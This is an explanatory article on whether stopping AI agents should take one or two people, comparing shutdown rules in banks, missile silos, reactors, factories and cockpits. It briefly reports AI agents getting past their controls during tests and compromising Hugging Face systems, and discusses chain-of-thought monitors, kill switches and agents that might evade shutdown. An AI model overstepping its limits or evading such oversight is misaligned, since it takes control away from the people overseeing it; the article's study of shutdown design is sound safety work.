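# Two-person authorisation for the emergency shutdown of AI systems

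## What do two-person authorisation and emergency shutdown mean?

Two-person authorisation is a safeguard that allows an action only when two authorised people take part in it. Banks use it for large payments, and armed forces, airlines and hospitals have their own versions. Emergency shutdown means stopping a system quickly because someone thinks letting it run is dangerous. Both ideas matter when an organisation decides how many people it should take to stop something, as companies that run AI agents now must. An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as email, a web browser or a company's databases.

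Suppose a firm leaves its agents working overnight. An alarm wakes the engineer on call because an agent assigned to tidy supplier records has begun logging in to an unrelated server. She cannot tell from the alarm whether the cause is a break-in, a fault or an odd instruction that a colleague left that afternoon. If the firm lets one person stop the agent, she can halt it within seconds, but may find in the morning that she stopped a legitimate job. If the firm requires two people, the agent keeps working while she rings a colleague, waits for him to wake up, explains what she is looking at and gets his agreement.

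OpenAI wrote a rule for roughly this situation after an incident in July 2026, when its agents got past their controls during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a default-to-stop deadline, which means the rule already requires a pause if staff are still unsure when time runs out. A person still has to carry out the pause, though OpenAI has said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

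### The decision rules

Strictly, a two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before an action can go ahead. People use the phrase loosely for several arrangements, and the engineer would face a quite different situation under each.

Under dual approval, an action happens only if both people agree. If one person wants to stop an agent but the other disagrees or can't be reached, the agent keeps running. An either-may-stop rule lets any one of several people stop the system alone, just as any passenger can pull the emergency handle on a train. The others may learn of the shutdown only afterwards. A quorum rule requires a set number of people from a larger group to agree, such as two of three. For example, a club may require any two of its three signatories to approve a bank payment, usually so that it can still make payments when one of them is away.

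Under all of these rules, the system stops once *k* of the *n* people with the power to stop it choose to do so. Dual approval requires two of two, an either-may-stop rule requires one of *n*, and a quorum rule usually requires a number in between. Suppose two engineers each judge either "stop" or "carry on". Of the four possible pairs of judgments, dual approval stops the system in one and an either-may-stop rule stops it in three. Dual approval therefore leads to fewer stops, both needed and needless. How many fewer depends on how often each person errs and on whether the two tend to make the same mistake.

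In an independent double check, the second person works out the answer without first seeing the first person's. The term describes how the second person reaches a view and leaves open how approvals are counted. Two shop assistants make an independent double check if they each count the till and then compare totals, but not if one glances at the other's total and initials it. The engineer who rings and asks "It's broken into the finance server, can I kill it?" may well get a second approval, but her colleague has heard her diagnosis before looking at anything. For an independent check, he would have to open the logs and form his own opinion before she told him hers. That takes longer than saying yes, which matters in an emergency. A firm can combine the check with dual approval or a quorum, and can also require one after a single person has already stopped the system.

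### Safe states, false stops and missed stops

The safe state of a system is the condition in which it does the least harm. A gas cooker is safest switched off, but cutting the engine of a car in the outside lane of a motorway puts the passengers in more danger than driving on to the hard shoulder. Likewise, an AI agent that drafts marketing copy can stop immediately, but one that helps to route emergency calls may need to hand its work to staff before it shuts down. According to The Indian Express (2026), power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life and might even create openings for cyber attacks.

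A false stop is a shutdown when there is no real emergency, like an office evacuating because burnt toast set off the smoke alarm. A missed stop is a failure to shut the system down in a real emergency, like the same office workers smelling smoke, assuming it is toast again, and staying at their desks. A stop that comes after most of the damage is done is close to a missed stop.

Both terms describe what was actually the case, not whether the person who had to choose chose well. If the supplier agent turns out to have had permission to use that server, the engineer's stop was false, but it may still have been the right decision given what she knew at ten past two. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, expects that people may have to decide whether to use an AI kill switch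 before they have all the information. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, two careful reviewers could look at the same logs a week later and disagree about whether the stop was false.

### Why starting and stopping are different problems

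Requiring two people to authorise an action also determines what happens when one of them is absent. If the rule applies to starting a dangerous action, the delay is usually tolerable because the action hasn't begun. For example, if nobody can find the second signatory for a payment, the money stays in the account and the payment goes out a day late. But if stopping a dangerous activity requires the same dual approval, the activity continues while the second person is absent.

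Waiting also costs more. A person who wants to start something can often afford to spend ten minutes on a second opinion. During a real emergency the harm may grow with each of those minutes. And a stop is frequently easier to reverse than a start: someone can run the halted job again in the morning, whereas a payment that has left for a fraudster's account may never come back. (There are exceptions. The car on the motorway is one of them.)

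Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action prevents one rogue or muddled person from setting it off. When the action is a shutdown, the same rule prevents one such person from causing an outage, but it also gives each of the two a veto, so one rogue or muddled person can keep a dangerous system running. An approver may also refuse without malice. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. A manager who will have to answer for those costs is a poor choice of second approver if the firm's main fear is that a necessary shutdown won't happen.

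Requiring two people's continuing consent for an agent to run is equivalent to letting either of them stop it, because either can withdraw consent. Nitzberg has suggested something similar in hardware, where every data-centre chip would have to receive a keep-alive signal each minute to go on working. Running would then require permission, and a chip would stop if the signal did not arrive.

Restarting a system should be treated like starting it. Once an engineer has halted the agent, there is normally time to investigate what it did, and a hasty restart can cause the original problem again. It is therefore consistent for a firm to let one person stop a system but require two people to give restart approval, the permission to run it again.

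### What shutting down an AI system consists of

The factory image of one big red switch fits AI badly. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch to Hall as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, likewise speaks of throttling and suspending as well as shutting down. A graded shutdown is a series of such measures, from slowing or pausing one task to switching off a whole model. The main ones, from the smallest to the largest, are these:

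| Action | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt one request or agent session | The task in hand | The agent's other sessions |
| Revoke credentials and network access | New logins and connections | The agent's own process, and jobs that other systems have already accepted |
| Suspend an account | Every agent that a customer or team runs under it | Other customers' use of the same model |
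| Stop inference (running the model to produce output) | The model's output for everyone whom those servers supply | Training, and copies on other servers |
| Stop training | Further changes to the model | Use of earlier versions |
| Lock the weights (the files that hold the trained model) | New copying and new loading of the model | Copies already in a server's memory or in other hands |

These actions are ordered by how much they affect, but a larger action does not always include the smaller ones. For example, locking the weights does not stop a server that has already loaded the model from running it. A company in serious trouble would have to take several of these actions at once.

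At least one commercial product already covers the first three rows. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and the product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Credentials are a sensible target because an agent can do little in other systems without them. They include API keys, which let one program use another's services, and sessions that are already logged in. These sessions are easy to forget, and changing the password does not necessarily end them.

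The difficulty of the larger shutdown actions seems to depend on their scale. Vermeer calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", since it literally means unplugging a cable. A company that controls the servers can cut their power or their network connection, but doing the same on a global scale is, in Vermeer's words, "an almost impossible thing to do". Axios reports that there is "no single plug to pull", because strong AI systems run across many computers. An opinion article in Gulf News concludes that a provider's control over its own service does not extend to independently operated versions of the model, and that any promise of a shutdown should state its limits. RAND also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

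Because shutdown has these grades, an on-call engineer deciding whether to stop a system usually also has to decide how much of it to stop. Halting a single session interrupts one job, while stopping inference for a whole model could interrupt thousands of customers. She may not have the access rights to stop a whole model. A firm could reasonably set different decision rules for the two actions.

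Even a shutdown that works perfectly does not undo what an agent has already done. Gulf News describes a hypothetical payment workflow, to which this example adds times. At 2.08 an agent sends a bank an instruction to pay £40,000 to a supplier. At 2.12 the engineer halts the agent, and at 2.13 she revokes its credentials. The bank had already accepted the instruction at 2.08, so its system still pays out at 3.00. To prevent the payment, she has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still open to cancellation, and then contact the bank. Likewise, halting further changes to customer records does not correct those the agent has already made. The dashboard may show no activity even though these problems remain. Requiring a second approval can add to them, because shutdown will not undo anything the agent sends out while the engineer waits for her colleague.

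### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has given the plainest official advice on stopping agents. It published the advice in a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will replace this interim post. The NCSC wrote mainly for organisations that build environments in which agents work with considerable autonomy.

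Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the NCSC's central advice on emergencies, that after a report of an incident "you should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt agent activity immediately. The NCSC added that, besides stopping the agent's own process, organisations may also need controls that rapidly restrict network access and cut communication between the agents and the infrastructure running the model. An agent program sends text to a model, often on another company's servers, and carries out the steps the model returns. Cutting the link to the model stops the program from receiving further steps, and cutting network access keeps it from acting on the ones it has.

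The NCSC also distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, where people approve actions before they occur, from human-on-the-loop systems, where people monitor and can intervene, and from systems that run with no human review. For higher-risk uses, it recommends real-time monitoring and human oversight, with named individuals or groups responsible for what the agents do. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had argued in a statement on the incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

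As Turner reports it, the advice treats starting and stopping differently. Where an agent needs the internet and a fixed list of permitted connections gives too little control, the NCSC suggests a proxy, an intermediary that can hold back a communication outside the agreed boundaries until a person approves it. The advice on halting an agent is to do it "immediately". This doesn't necessarily mean letting one person act alone, because a firm with two engineers on duty together could perhaps act immediately and still require dual approval, though a firm with only one engineer awake could not. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company that sells products in this area, went further in a comment to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. He said that an agent is like a user who works nights and weekends, and that someone must be able to stop it "without a meeting".

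The NCSC suggests that organisations consider running their experiments in office hours at first, while more people are around to watch, and move to unattended hours, such as nights and weekends, once the controls have proved effective.

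## Why does launching a missile take two people and stopping a reactor one?

At a nuclear power station, one operator may shut down the reactor without asking anybody. In a US Air Force missile control centre, two officers normally can't fire a missile even if they agree to, because they also need an order, a code and a vote from another crew. The practices differ mainly because a fault in a running reactor may get worse by the minute if nobody acts, whereas a missile that nobody launches stays in its silo.

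### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found that companies looking after other people's valuables used the two-person rule about a century before the Cold War. People often trace the rule to the Cold War and its pairs of launch keys.

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes with two locks and two different keys. The company left one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Thieves still opened them, because their ringleader, Edward Ager, had obtained copies of both keys. An insider supplied a wax impression of the London key, and Ager made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

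In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault. If the vault had a time lock, which keeps it shut until a chosen hour, a second person was to confirm the hour. The committee worried about lawsuits as much as theft. It complained that some attendants handled both keys to a customer's deposit box out of the customer's sight, which left the company unable to prove that its staff had taken nothing. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company had told the Supreme Court of Illinois that its safes opened only with two keys or two combinations, one belonging to the renter and the other to the company.

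The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is National Security Action Memorandum 160, which President Kennedy issued on 6 June 1962. It concerns coded locks for weapons held by NATO members and contains little about pairs of people. A Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites dates the idea of such locks to as early as 1958. The memorandum shows that the concern about lone individuals existed by 1962, but it doesn't show when the military first adopted a two-person rule or that it copied the banks, a link Pedersen offers as a theory. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), an entry in an online primer on nuclear weapons, lists the rule's history among the things still to be added. Stories that credit the rule to one inventor or one frightening incident should be treated as unconfirmed.

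The bank cases also show that a two-person rule, which works against one bad actor, can fail completely when somebody gains power over both people, however the keys are arranged. In December 2004 robbers took hostages from the households of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, both of whom had keys to the vault, and made the men let them in after closing time. The robbers left with £26.5 million.

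### What the Air Force requires of the two people

The U.S. Air Force's two-person rule, called the Two-Person Concept, is meant to prevent anyone working alone from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or one of its critical components (*Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, 2013). The rule is therefore meant to prevent honest mistakes as well as sabotage. The wording goes back at least to the 1993 version of the document.

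Both members of a two-person team must have passed a reliability programme that assesses their fitness for nuclear work. They must also have had the safety training, know the requirements of the task, and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. A cook standing beside a technician would not count as the second person, because he wouldn't know if the technician connected the wrong cable. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance can't pair up with someone inside.

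The Air Force applies the rule in "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. If a lone person in the zone could have tampered with a weapon, that counts as a violation, and staff must report it even if nothing happened. Someone may still go into a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, provided that it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is.

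The U.S. Air Force also requires the team to take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop an incorrect procedure. The partners don't have to agree first. If they did, the person doing something wrong could refuse to be stopped. The two-person rule for working on a warhead therefore lets the work continue only while both people accept it, and lets either of them stop it.

Staff may depart from the rule in an emergency, when there is an immediate threat to the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon. For example, if a fire breaks out while a technician's partner is unconscious, the technician can deal with it without waiting for a replacement. The instruction excludes war-plan exercises from this exception, presumably because staff could otherwise use a realistic drill as an excuse to cut corners.

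The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allows commanders to deviate from safety rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The rules also apply in wartime. An emergency can therefore excuse someone for acting alone to protect a weapon, but not to launch it.

### How a Minuteman launch works

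The United States has kept Minuteman intercontinental missiles in underground silos since the early 1960s. Only the president can authorise a launch, so the two-person rule applies to the people who carry out the order but not to the president.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the two officers at Delta One, a Cold War control centre, would have launched a missile. An alarm would sound and a coded message would come over the loudspeakers. After checking that the message was genuine, the officers would open a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel and take out two launch keys. Such safes had two locks, and each officer knew the combination to only one. Each officer would then put a key into his own console. As the commander read out the message's codes, the deputy would check and repeat them, and the two would turn their keys in unison.

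The key switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both at once. Even after both keys were turned, the missiles would not have launched until a second vote arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post. The whole sequence would still have taken less than five minutes for the Minuteman II, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

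To launch the current missile, the Minuteman III, two officers must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously. The Albuquerque Journal reports that each operator needs both hands, so one person couldn't turn them all alone. Both officers must also authenticate the order before they enable the missiles or send a launch command, so the deputy can't just rely on the commander's word that the order is genuine.

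Checking the message protects against a false order, and the distance between the switches protects against one officer acting alone. Neither measure would stop two officers who had agreed to disobey, so the system relies partly on the other crew to prevent that. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an officer says in *The myth of the big red button* (Wiese), an article from the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing. Each crew has two officers, so a normal launch needs at least four people.

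### Who can block a launch?

Control centres can also cancel, or "inhibit", a launch command. Each of the five control centres in a Minuteman squadron can monitor and command all fifty of the squadron's silos. The U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two centres to watch each silo and be able to inhibit a launch command sent to it. When a crew sees signs of an unauthorised launch command, it must begin the inhibit procedure immediately. The rule does not require the crew to consult another centre first.

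A launch vote from only one control centre starts a timer, which gives the other centres time to notice the vote and inhibit it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required the timer to run for at least 30 minutes in some versions of the system and at least six hours in another. If nobody cancels the vote, it can take effect, so the force can still carry out an order after an attack has destroyed most of the control centres. The officer's statement to Wiese is therefore true of a normal launch but leaves out this backup.

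OpenAI's deadline for AI alarms also happens to be 30 minutes, but a lack of response there leads to a pause, whereas the missile vote stands if the other crews don't respond.

Within this one weapon system, therefore, a prompt launch takes votes from two centres, but one other centre is enough to cancel a lone vote. That centre has a crew of two officers. One of them may sleep on duty in ordinary conditions, so the other may have to deal with the first warning alone, but the published rules don't spell out whether one person can complete the inhibit procedure. More importantly, several centres can override a centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, according to Wiese, so a single crew can block a rogue crew but not a launch ordered by the president.

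The Air Force also prevents a missile from launching when the means of stopping a launch fails. If one centre can send a launch command to a silo and no other centre can monitor and inhibit it, staff must lock the silo's safety switch in the safe position by hand or fit safing pins to the missile. They must do the same if a missile cannot respond to an inhibit command, unless it has already entered a mode in which it can't launch. An organisation that runs AI agents could likewise suspend any agent whose shutdown control failed its latest test.

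### Coded locks and split codes

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or firing until someone enters the right code. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired President Kennedy's science advisory committee, wrote in a paper attached to the 1962 memorandum that the locks were meant to protect weapons against "an individual psychotic", unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a tense moment, and a group that seized them by force. They would also meet the legal and political requirements of keeping American weapons under American control.

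A two-person rule does little to stop an armed group, which can overpower two guards. A coded lock helps because the people at the weapon don't have the code, so they can't launch it unless someone elsewhere agrees.

The people who set the codes had to be trustworthy too, so the military split that job between two people. According to a 1973 Sandia report that Pedersen describes, one person would set half of a code and another would set the other half. On one five-digit lock, each person set two digits, and both could see the middle digit.

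An outsider faces 100,000 possible codes, but a person who has set two digits and seen the middle one has only two left to guess, which leaves 100 possibilities. If the lock allowed unlimited attempts, he could try them all in about 17 minutes, at ten seconds each.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of dividing a secret that avoids this problem. Suppose two people must combine their shares. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one point reveals nothing about the secret. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. To require *k* people instead of two, Shamir used a curve that takes *k* points to determine (a polynomial of degree *k* − 1). Any *k* of the *n* people with shares can then recover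 the secret, but *k* − 1 of them learn nothing, so nobody has to enforce the quorum.

The Minuteman launch system has its own coded lock, and its history shows how a code can take over work from a second person. Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had served on launch crews, maintains that before 1977 the code for enabling the missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's evidence includes a 1973 technical manual with instructions to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. The manual establishes the normal setting, but we have to infer from the checklist and Blair's memory that the switches stayed at zero for a launch. Still, it is hard to see when a crew would have entered another code.

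Whichever side is right, the equipment changed in 1977 because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted fewer crews and was willing to let one officer sleep during a shift. Blair says officers had been sleeping all along, in violation of the two-person rule. The command had to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept", according to its own history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It therefore removed the enable code from the control centres, so that a crew would receive it only with a launch order. Withholding the code made up for relaxing the rule that the two officers watch each other.

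### "Never" and "always"

Nuclear weapons must never fire without authority, but they must always fire when the president orders it. *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a chapter of U.S. Air Force doctrine, calls this conflict the "usability paradox". An enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, but the weapons must not be so easy to use that one person or a mechanical fault could set them off.

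Requiring another person's agreement makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes an authorised launch less reliable. If the commander needs the deputy, a deputy who refuses, panics or has a heart attack can prevent an authorised launch. To reduce this risk, the Air Force has spare crews, lets several centres override one that inhibits an authorised launch, and keeps aircraft that can send the launch command themselves. According to Wiese, its reliability programme screens out both people who might launch without orders and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

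By contrast, the Navy's submarine missiles had no permissive action links (coded locks) as of 1987. Pedersen, citing the Brookings study, reports that the Navy relied on the large number of people involved in a launch. The captain announced the order to the whole crew, two teams of officers verified it, and crew members outside the launch sequence held the keys until then. A crew that had to wait for a code might never receive it, because a submarine may be out of contact when the code is needed.

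A rule for emergency shutdown faces the same conflict, since the person in charge wants the system always to stop when there is danger and never to stop on a whim. The missile force puts so much effort into preventing a false launch because one could kill millions of people and nobody could call the missile back. A false stop is usually much less serious, so an industry can accept more false stops in order to miss fewer necessary ones.

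### One operator can stop a reactor

Tripping a reactor, or scramming it, means shutting it down rapidly. In most power reactors the control rods drop or shoot into the core and end the nuclear chain reaction within a few seconds. Automatic equipment does this when readings such as pressure or power pass set limits. An operator can also do it by hand.

The American standard ANSI N18.7 of 1976, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed as guidance for power stations, gives reactor operators both the authority and the responsibility to shut down the reactor. Operators should do so when they judge that its safety is in jeopardy, or when readings pass a trip limit and the automatic shutdown fails. Because shutting down is a responsibility as well as a power, an operator who sees the danger and waits for someone else to agree has failed in the job.

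A second opinion would often be easy to get, because NRC rules require a licensed senior operator in the control room of a running reactor, in addition to the operator at the controls. Dual approval might take only a few seconds, but the standard doesn't require it. Those seconds could matter, and the senior operator might be busy with another alarm or make the wrong decision.

The controls reflect the same choice. In boiling-water reactors built by General Electric, a full manual trip takes more than one button because the trip system has separate halves. Requiring more than one button protects against an accidental trip, but one operator can still press them all, whereas missile designers put the launch switches where one officer couldn't reach both.

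A failure at the Salem power station in New Jersey shows why operators need the power to trip a reactor. On 25 February 1983, the automatic system at Unit 1 signalled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods failed to open. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. In that half-minute the operators had to notice that the reactor was still running and act, which left little time for discussion.

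When a reactor trips falsely, the company loses the electricity it would have sold, rapid changes in temperature and pressure wear the plant's equipment, and the grid loses a large power station without warning. However, designers expect trips. Engineers have already studied the condition the reactor enters, and the plant has equipment and rehearsed procedures for handling it.

### When staff may break the licence

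Sometimes a reactor's licence forbids the safest action. Suppose the licence requires staff to keep a certain valve shut while the reactor is running, but in an accident, opening that valve is the only quick way to get water to the core. Licence conditions can't cover every combination of failures, so in 1983 the NRC added two paragraphs to its regulations, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), to deal with such cases.

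Paragraph (x) lets the licence holder take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification (a detailed operating limit in the licence). It may do so only in an emergency, when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. Staff therefore have to prove only that no such alternative was evident at the time, even if one is identified later.

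Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator before anyone takes the action. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The company must also report the departure to the NRC, normally within an hour. An ordinary operator who wants to open the valve needs a second person's agreement. A senior operator could apparently approve his own action, so the rule concerns the approver's rank more than the number of people involved.

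The NRC thus requires more approval to depart from the licence than to trip the reactor, even in an emergency. A trip puts the plant in a condition its designers planned for, whereas opening the forbidden valve puts it in one the licence was written to prevent. A second look is worth having there if it takes only seconds. It usually does, because a senior operator must already be in the control room of a running reactor. The same check would take much longer for the engineer in the earlier example, who had to wake a colleague at ten past two in the morning.

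### The red button on a machine

Factories have the simplest version of a one-person stop. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers. The action is usually pressing a red button on a yellow background or pulling a cord that runs along a conveyor belt. The person who does this may be an operator, a cleaner or a visitor. The stop command must override all other commands to the machine.

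The standard allows two categories of emergency stop, because cutting the power at once isn't always best. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps it on until the machine has come to a controlled halt and then cuts it. A heavy saw blade, for instance, may stop sooner if the motor brakes it than if it is left to coast. The machine's designer must choose the category in advance and make sure that stopping doesn't create a new hazard, so the person at the button only has to decide whether to press it.

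The emergency stop button stays in after someone presses it, and a person has to release it by hand at the same place. Releasing it must not restart the machine, which needs a separate command. Otherwise, a worker might twist the button back out and start the rollers while a colleague still had an arm in them. The standard therefore splits the restart into two decisions, though one person can make both. Many factories also have each maintenance worker fit a personal lock, and the machine can't start until all of them have removed their own.

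### Restarting a reactor

Nuclear power stations have much more formal procedures for a restart than for a trip. Under the same 1976 standard that lets one operator shut down a reactor without explaining why beforehand, staff must work out why it tripped and establish that it can run safely before they return it to power. A senior operator must be at the plant to direct the restart.

The failure at Salem on 25 February was the second in four days. The automatic trip had also failed on 22 February, but an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so the shutdown looked normal. The staff restarted the reactor without realising that the automatic system had failed, and found out only when they reviewed the records after the second failure.

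In July 1983 the NRC responded by telling power companies, in Generic Letter 83-28, to describe how they would analyse unplanned shutdowns and decide whether a restart was safe. They had to specify who had the authority to make that decision, what qualifications those people must have, and the criteria for when an event needed an independent assessment. A review of this kind would have had a good chance of catching the fault on 22 February, because the plant's computer had recorded the order of events.

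Reviewing a restart causes a delay that costs money, but the reactor is already shut down, so the reviewers can spend an afternoon on printouts that the operator had no time to read. A second person is therefore much more useful at the restart than at the shutdown, and the same reasoning supports requiring approval to restart an AI system that someone has halted.

### Why switching something off isn't always a stop

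The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows that a rule about stopping has to specify what is being stopped. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 failed. The reactor tripped automatically within seconds, as it should have. But a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, because the material in its core is still radioactive. This heat starts at about 6 or 7% of full power, which is well over 100 megawatts for a reactor of that size. It falls quickly, but for many hours it can melt the core if cooling water doesn't carry it away.

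A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators believed it had closed because the control room light showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the system.

The operators then saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. They took this to mean that the whole system had too much water, which they had been trained to avoid. In fact it was losing water through the open valve. Within about five minutes of the accident's start, they had shut off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core had been without water for some time, and about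 half of the core eventually melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on through its early stages.

The pumps were protecting the core, so cutting them back moved the plant away from its safe state. To someone watching the controls, it would have looked cautious, because the pumps appeared to be doing too much. A rule that let any one person stop anything would have allowed it. A second approver might not have prevented it either, because several trained people were in the control room early in the accident, reading the same misleading instruments.

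The same distinction applies to AI systems. Halting an agent and switching off the program that monitors it both stop software, but switching off the monitor removes the means of noticing that something is wrong. A firm could sensibly let one engineer halt the agent but require two to switch off the monitor.

A second person is therefore needed when an action moves a system away from its safe state, whatever the action is called. Examples include launching a missile, restarting a reactor and turning off its emergency cooling. Whoever sees the danger first can act alone to move the system towards its safe state, for instance by inhibiting a lone launch vote or tripping a reactor. This principle is harder to apply when switching a system off is not safe, as with an aircraft engine in flight.

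## When is shutting something down dangerous enough to need a second person?

A crew may have to shut down a burning engine in flight, but the aircraft still needs thrust to reach a runway. A twin-engined airliner can climb, cruise and land on one engine, so losing the faulty one is manageable. If the crew shuts down the healthy engine by mistake, the aircraft may lose all thrust. Airlines therefore teach the two pilots to agree on which engine they are stopping before either moves a control, whereas a reactor operator may trip the reactor alone.

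### How two pilots shut down one engine

When an engine fails, the crew first settles who does what. According to the travel site The Points Guy, the pilot flying announces "I have control" and the other becomes the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying steers and watches the speed, while the pilot monitoring usually handles the radio and reads the checklists.

Pilots put flying first because an aircraft can get out of control faster than most engine faults can destroy it. With thrust on only one side, the nose swings towards the failed engine, and just after take-off a loss of speed can lead to a stall within seconds. A guide for flight crews on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, warns that crews are more likely to start diagnosing the fault at once, instead of flying, when the noise and shaking are more violent. Many airlines tell their pilots to leave a failed engine alone until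 they have the aircraft under control and at least 400 feet above the ground.

Suppose the right engine, number two, is on fire. On a typical Boeing, the crew disconnects the automatic throttle, pulls the engine's thrust lever back to idle, moves its fuel switch to "cutoff" and pulls its fire handle, which closes further valves and arms the extinguisher. For each of the last three steps, one pilot puts a hand on the control and asks, for example, "Number two fuel switch, confirm?" The other pilot checks that the hand is on the right control and answers "Confirmed" before the control is moved.

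Touching the control matters because people can say "right" while reaching for the left. On one US Navy aircraft, the two engines' fuel shutoff valves sit one behind the other, and pilots easily confuse them. One pilot therefore points at the valve and waits for the other to say "concur".

The confirmation is dual approval applied to a shutdown, and it takes a few seconds. In most cockpits, though, only training enforces it. Either pilot can reach and move every control, which is necessary if the other has collapsed. A pseudonymous contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Disagree button for engine shutdown* objected to designs that need both pilots to act for this reason. A forum post is weak evidence about airline practice, but the objection is valid regardless of its source.

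Pilots do the urgent steps from memory and read the rest from a checklist. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes two engine shutdown procedures used by British Midland's 737 crews. The procedure for fire, severe damage or separation began with actions from memory. For an ordinary engine failure, crews read every step from the checklist, since they have time to read when an engine has merely stopped. In either case, jobs such as preparing for a single-engine landing can wait for the checklist.

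The order of the steps also helps, because the early ones are easier to reverse. A pilot can push a thrust lever forward again in a second. Restarting an engine after cutting off its fuel takes longer and may need more height than the aircraft has, and extinguishing agent can't be recovered once it is discharged. British Midland's manual told captains to consider whether running an engine at reduced power would be safer than shutting it down.

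### Kegworth: two pilots agree on the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine of British Midland flight 92 as the plane climbed from Heathrow towards Belfast with 126 people on board. The crew shut down the undamaged right engine instead. Trimble, who led the investigation for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders.

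| Time after the vibration began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | The aircraft shakes and the pilots smell burning |
| 0 min 19 s | The commander orders the right engine throttled back, and the shaking stops almost at once |
| 0 min 43 s | He orders the engine shut down, then decides to wait and see |
| 2 min 7 s | The crew cuts off the right engine's fuel |
| 7 min 23 s | The commander starts to review what they saw, and radio messages interrupt him |
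| 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground beside the M1 motorway |

Forty-seven passengers died, and 74 of the 79 survivors had serious injuries.

Boeing's training required pilots to evaluate all the cockpit indications and positively identify a problem before acting. When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one." The commander answered, "Okay, throttle it back," so the two had nominally agreed on which engine was at fault.

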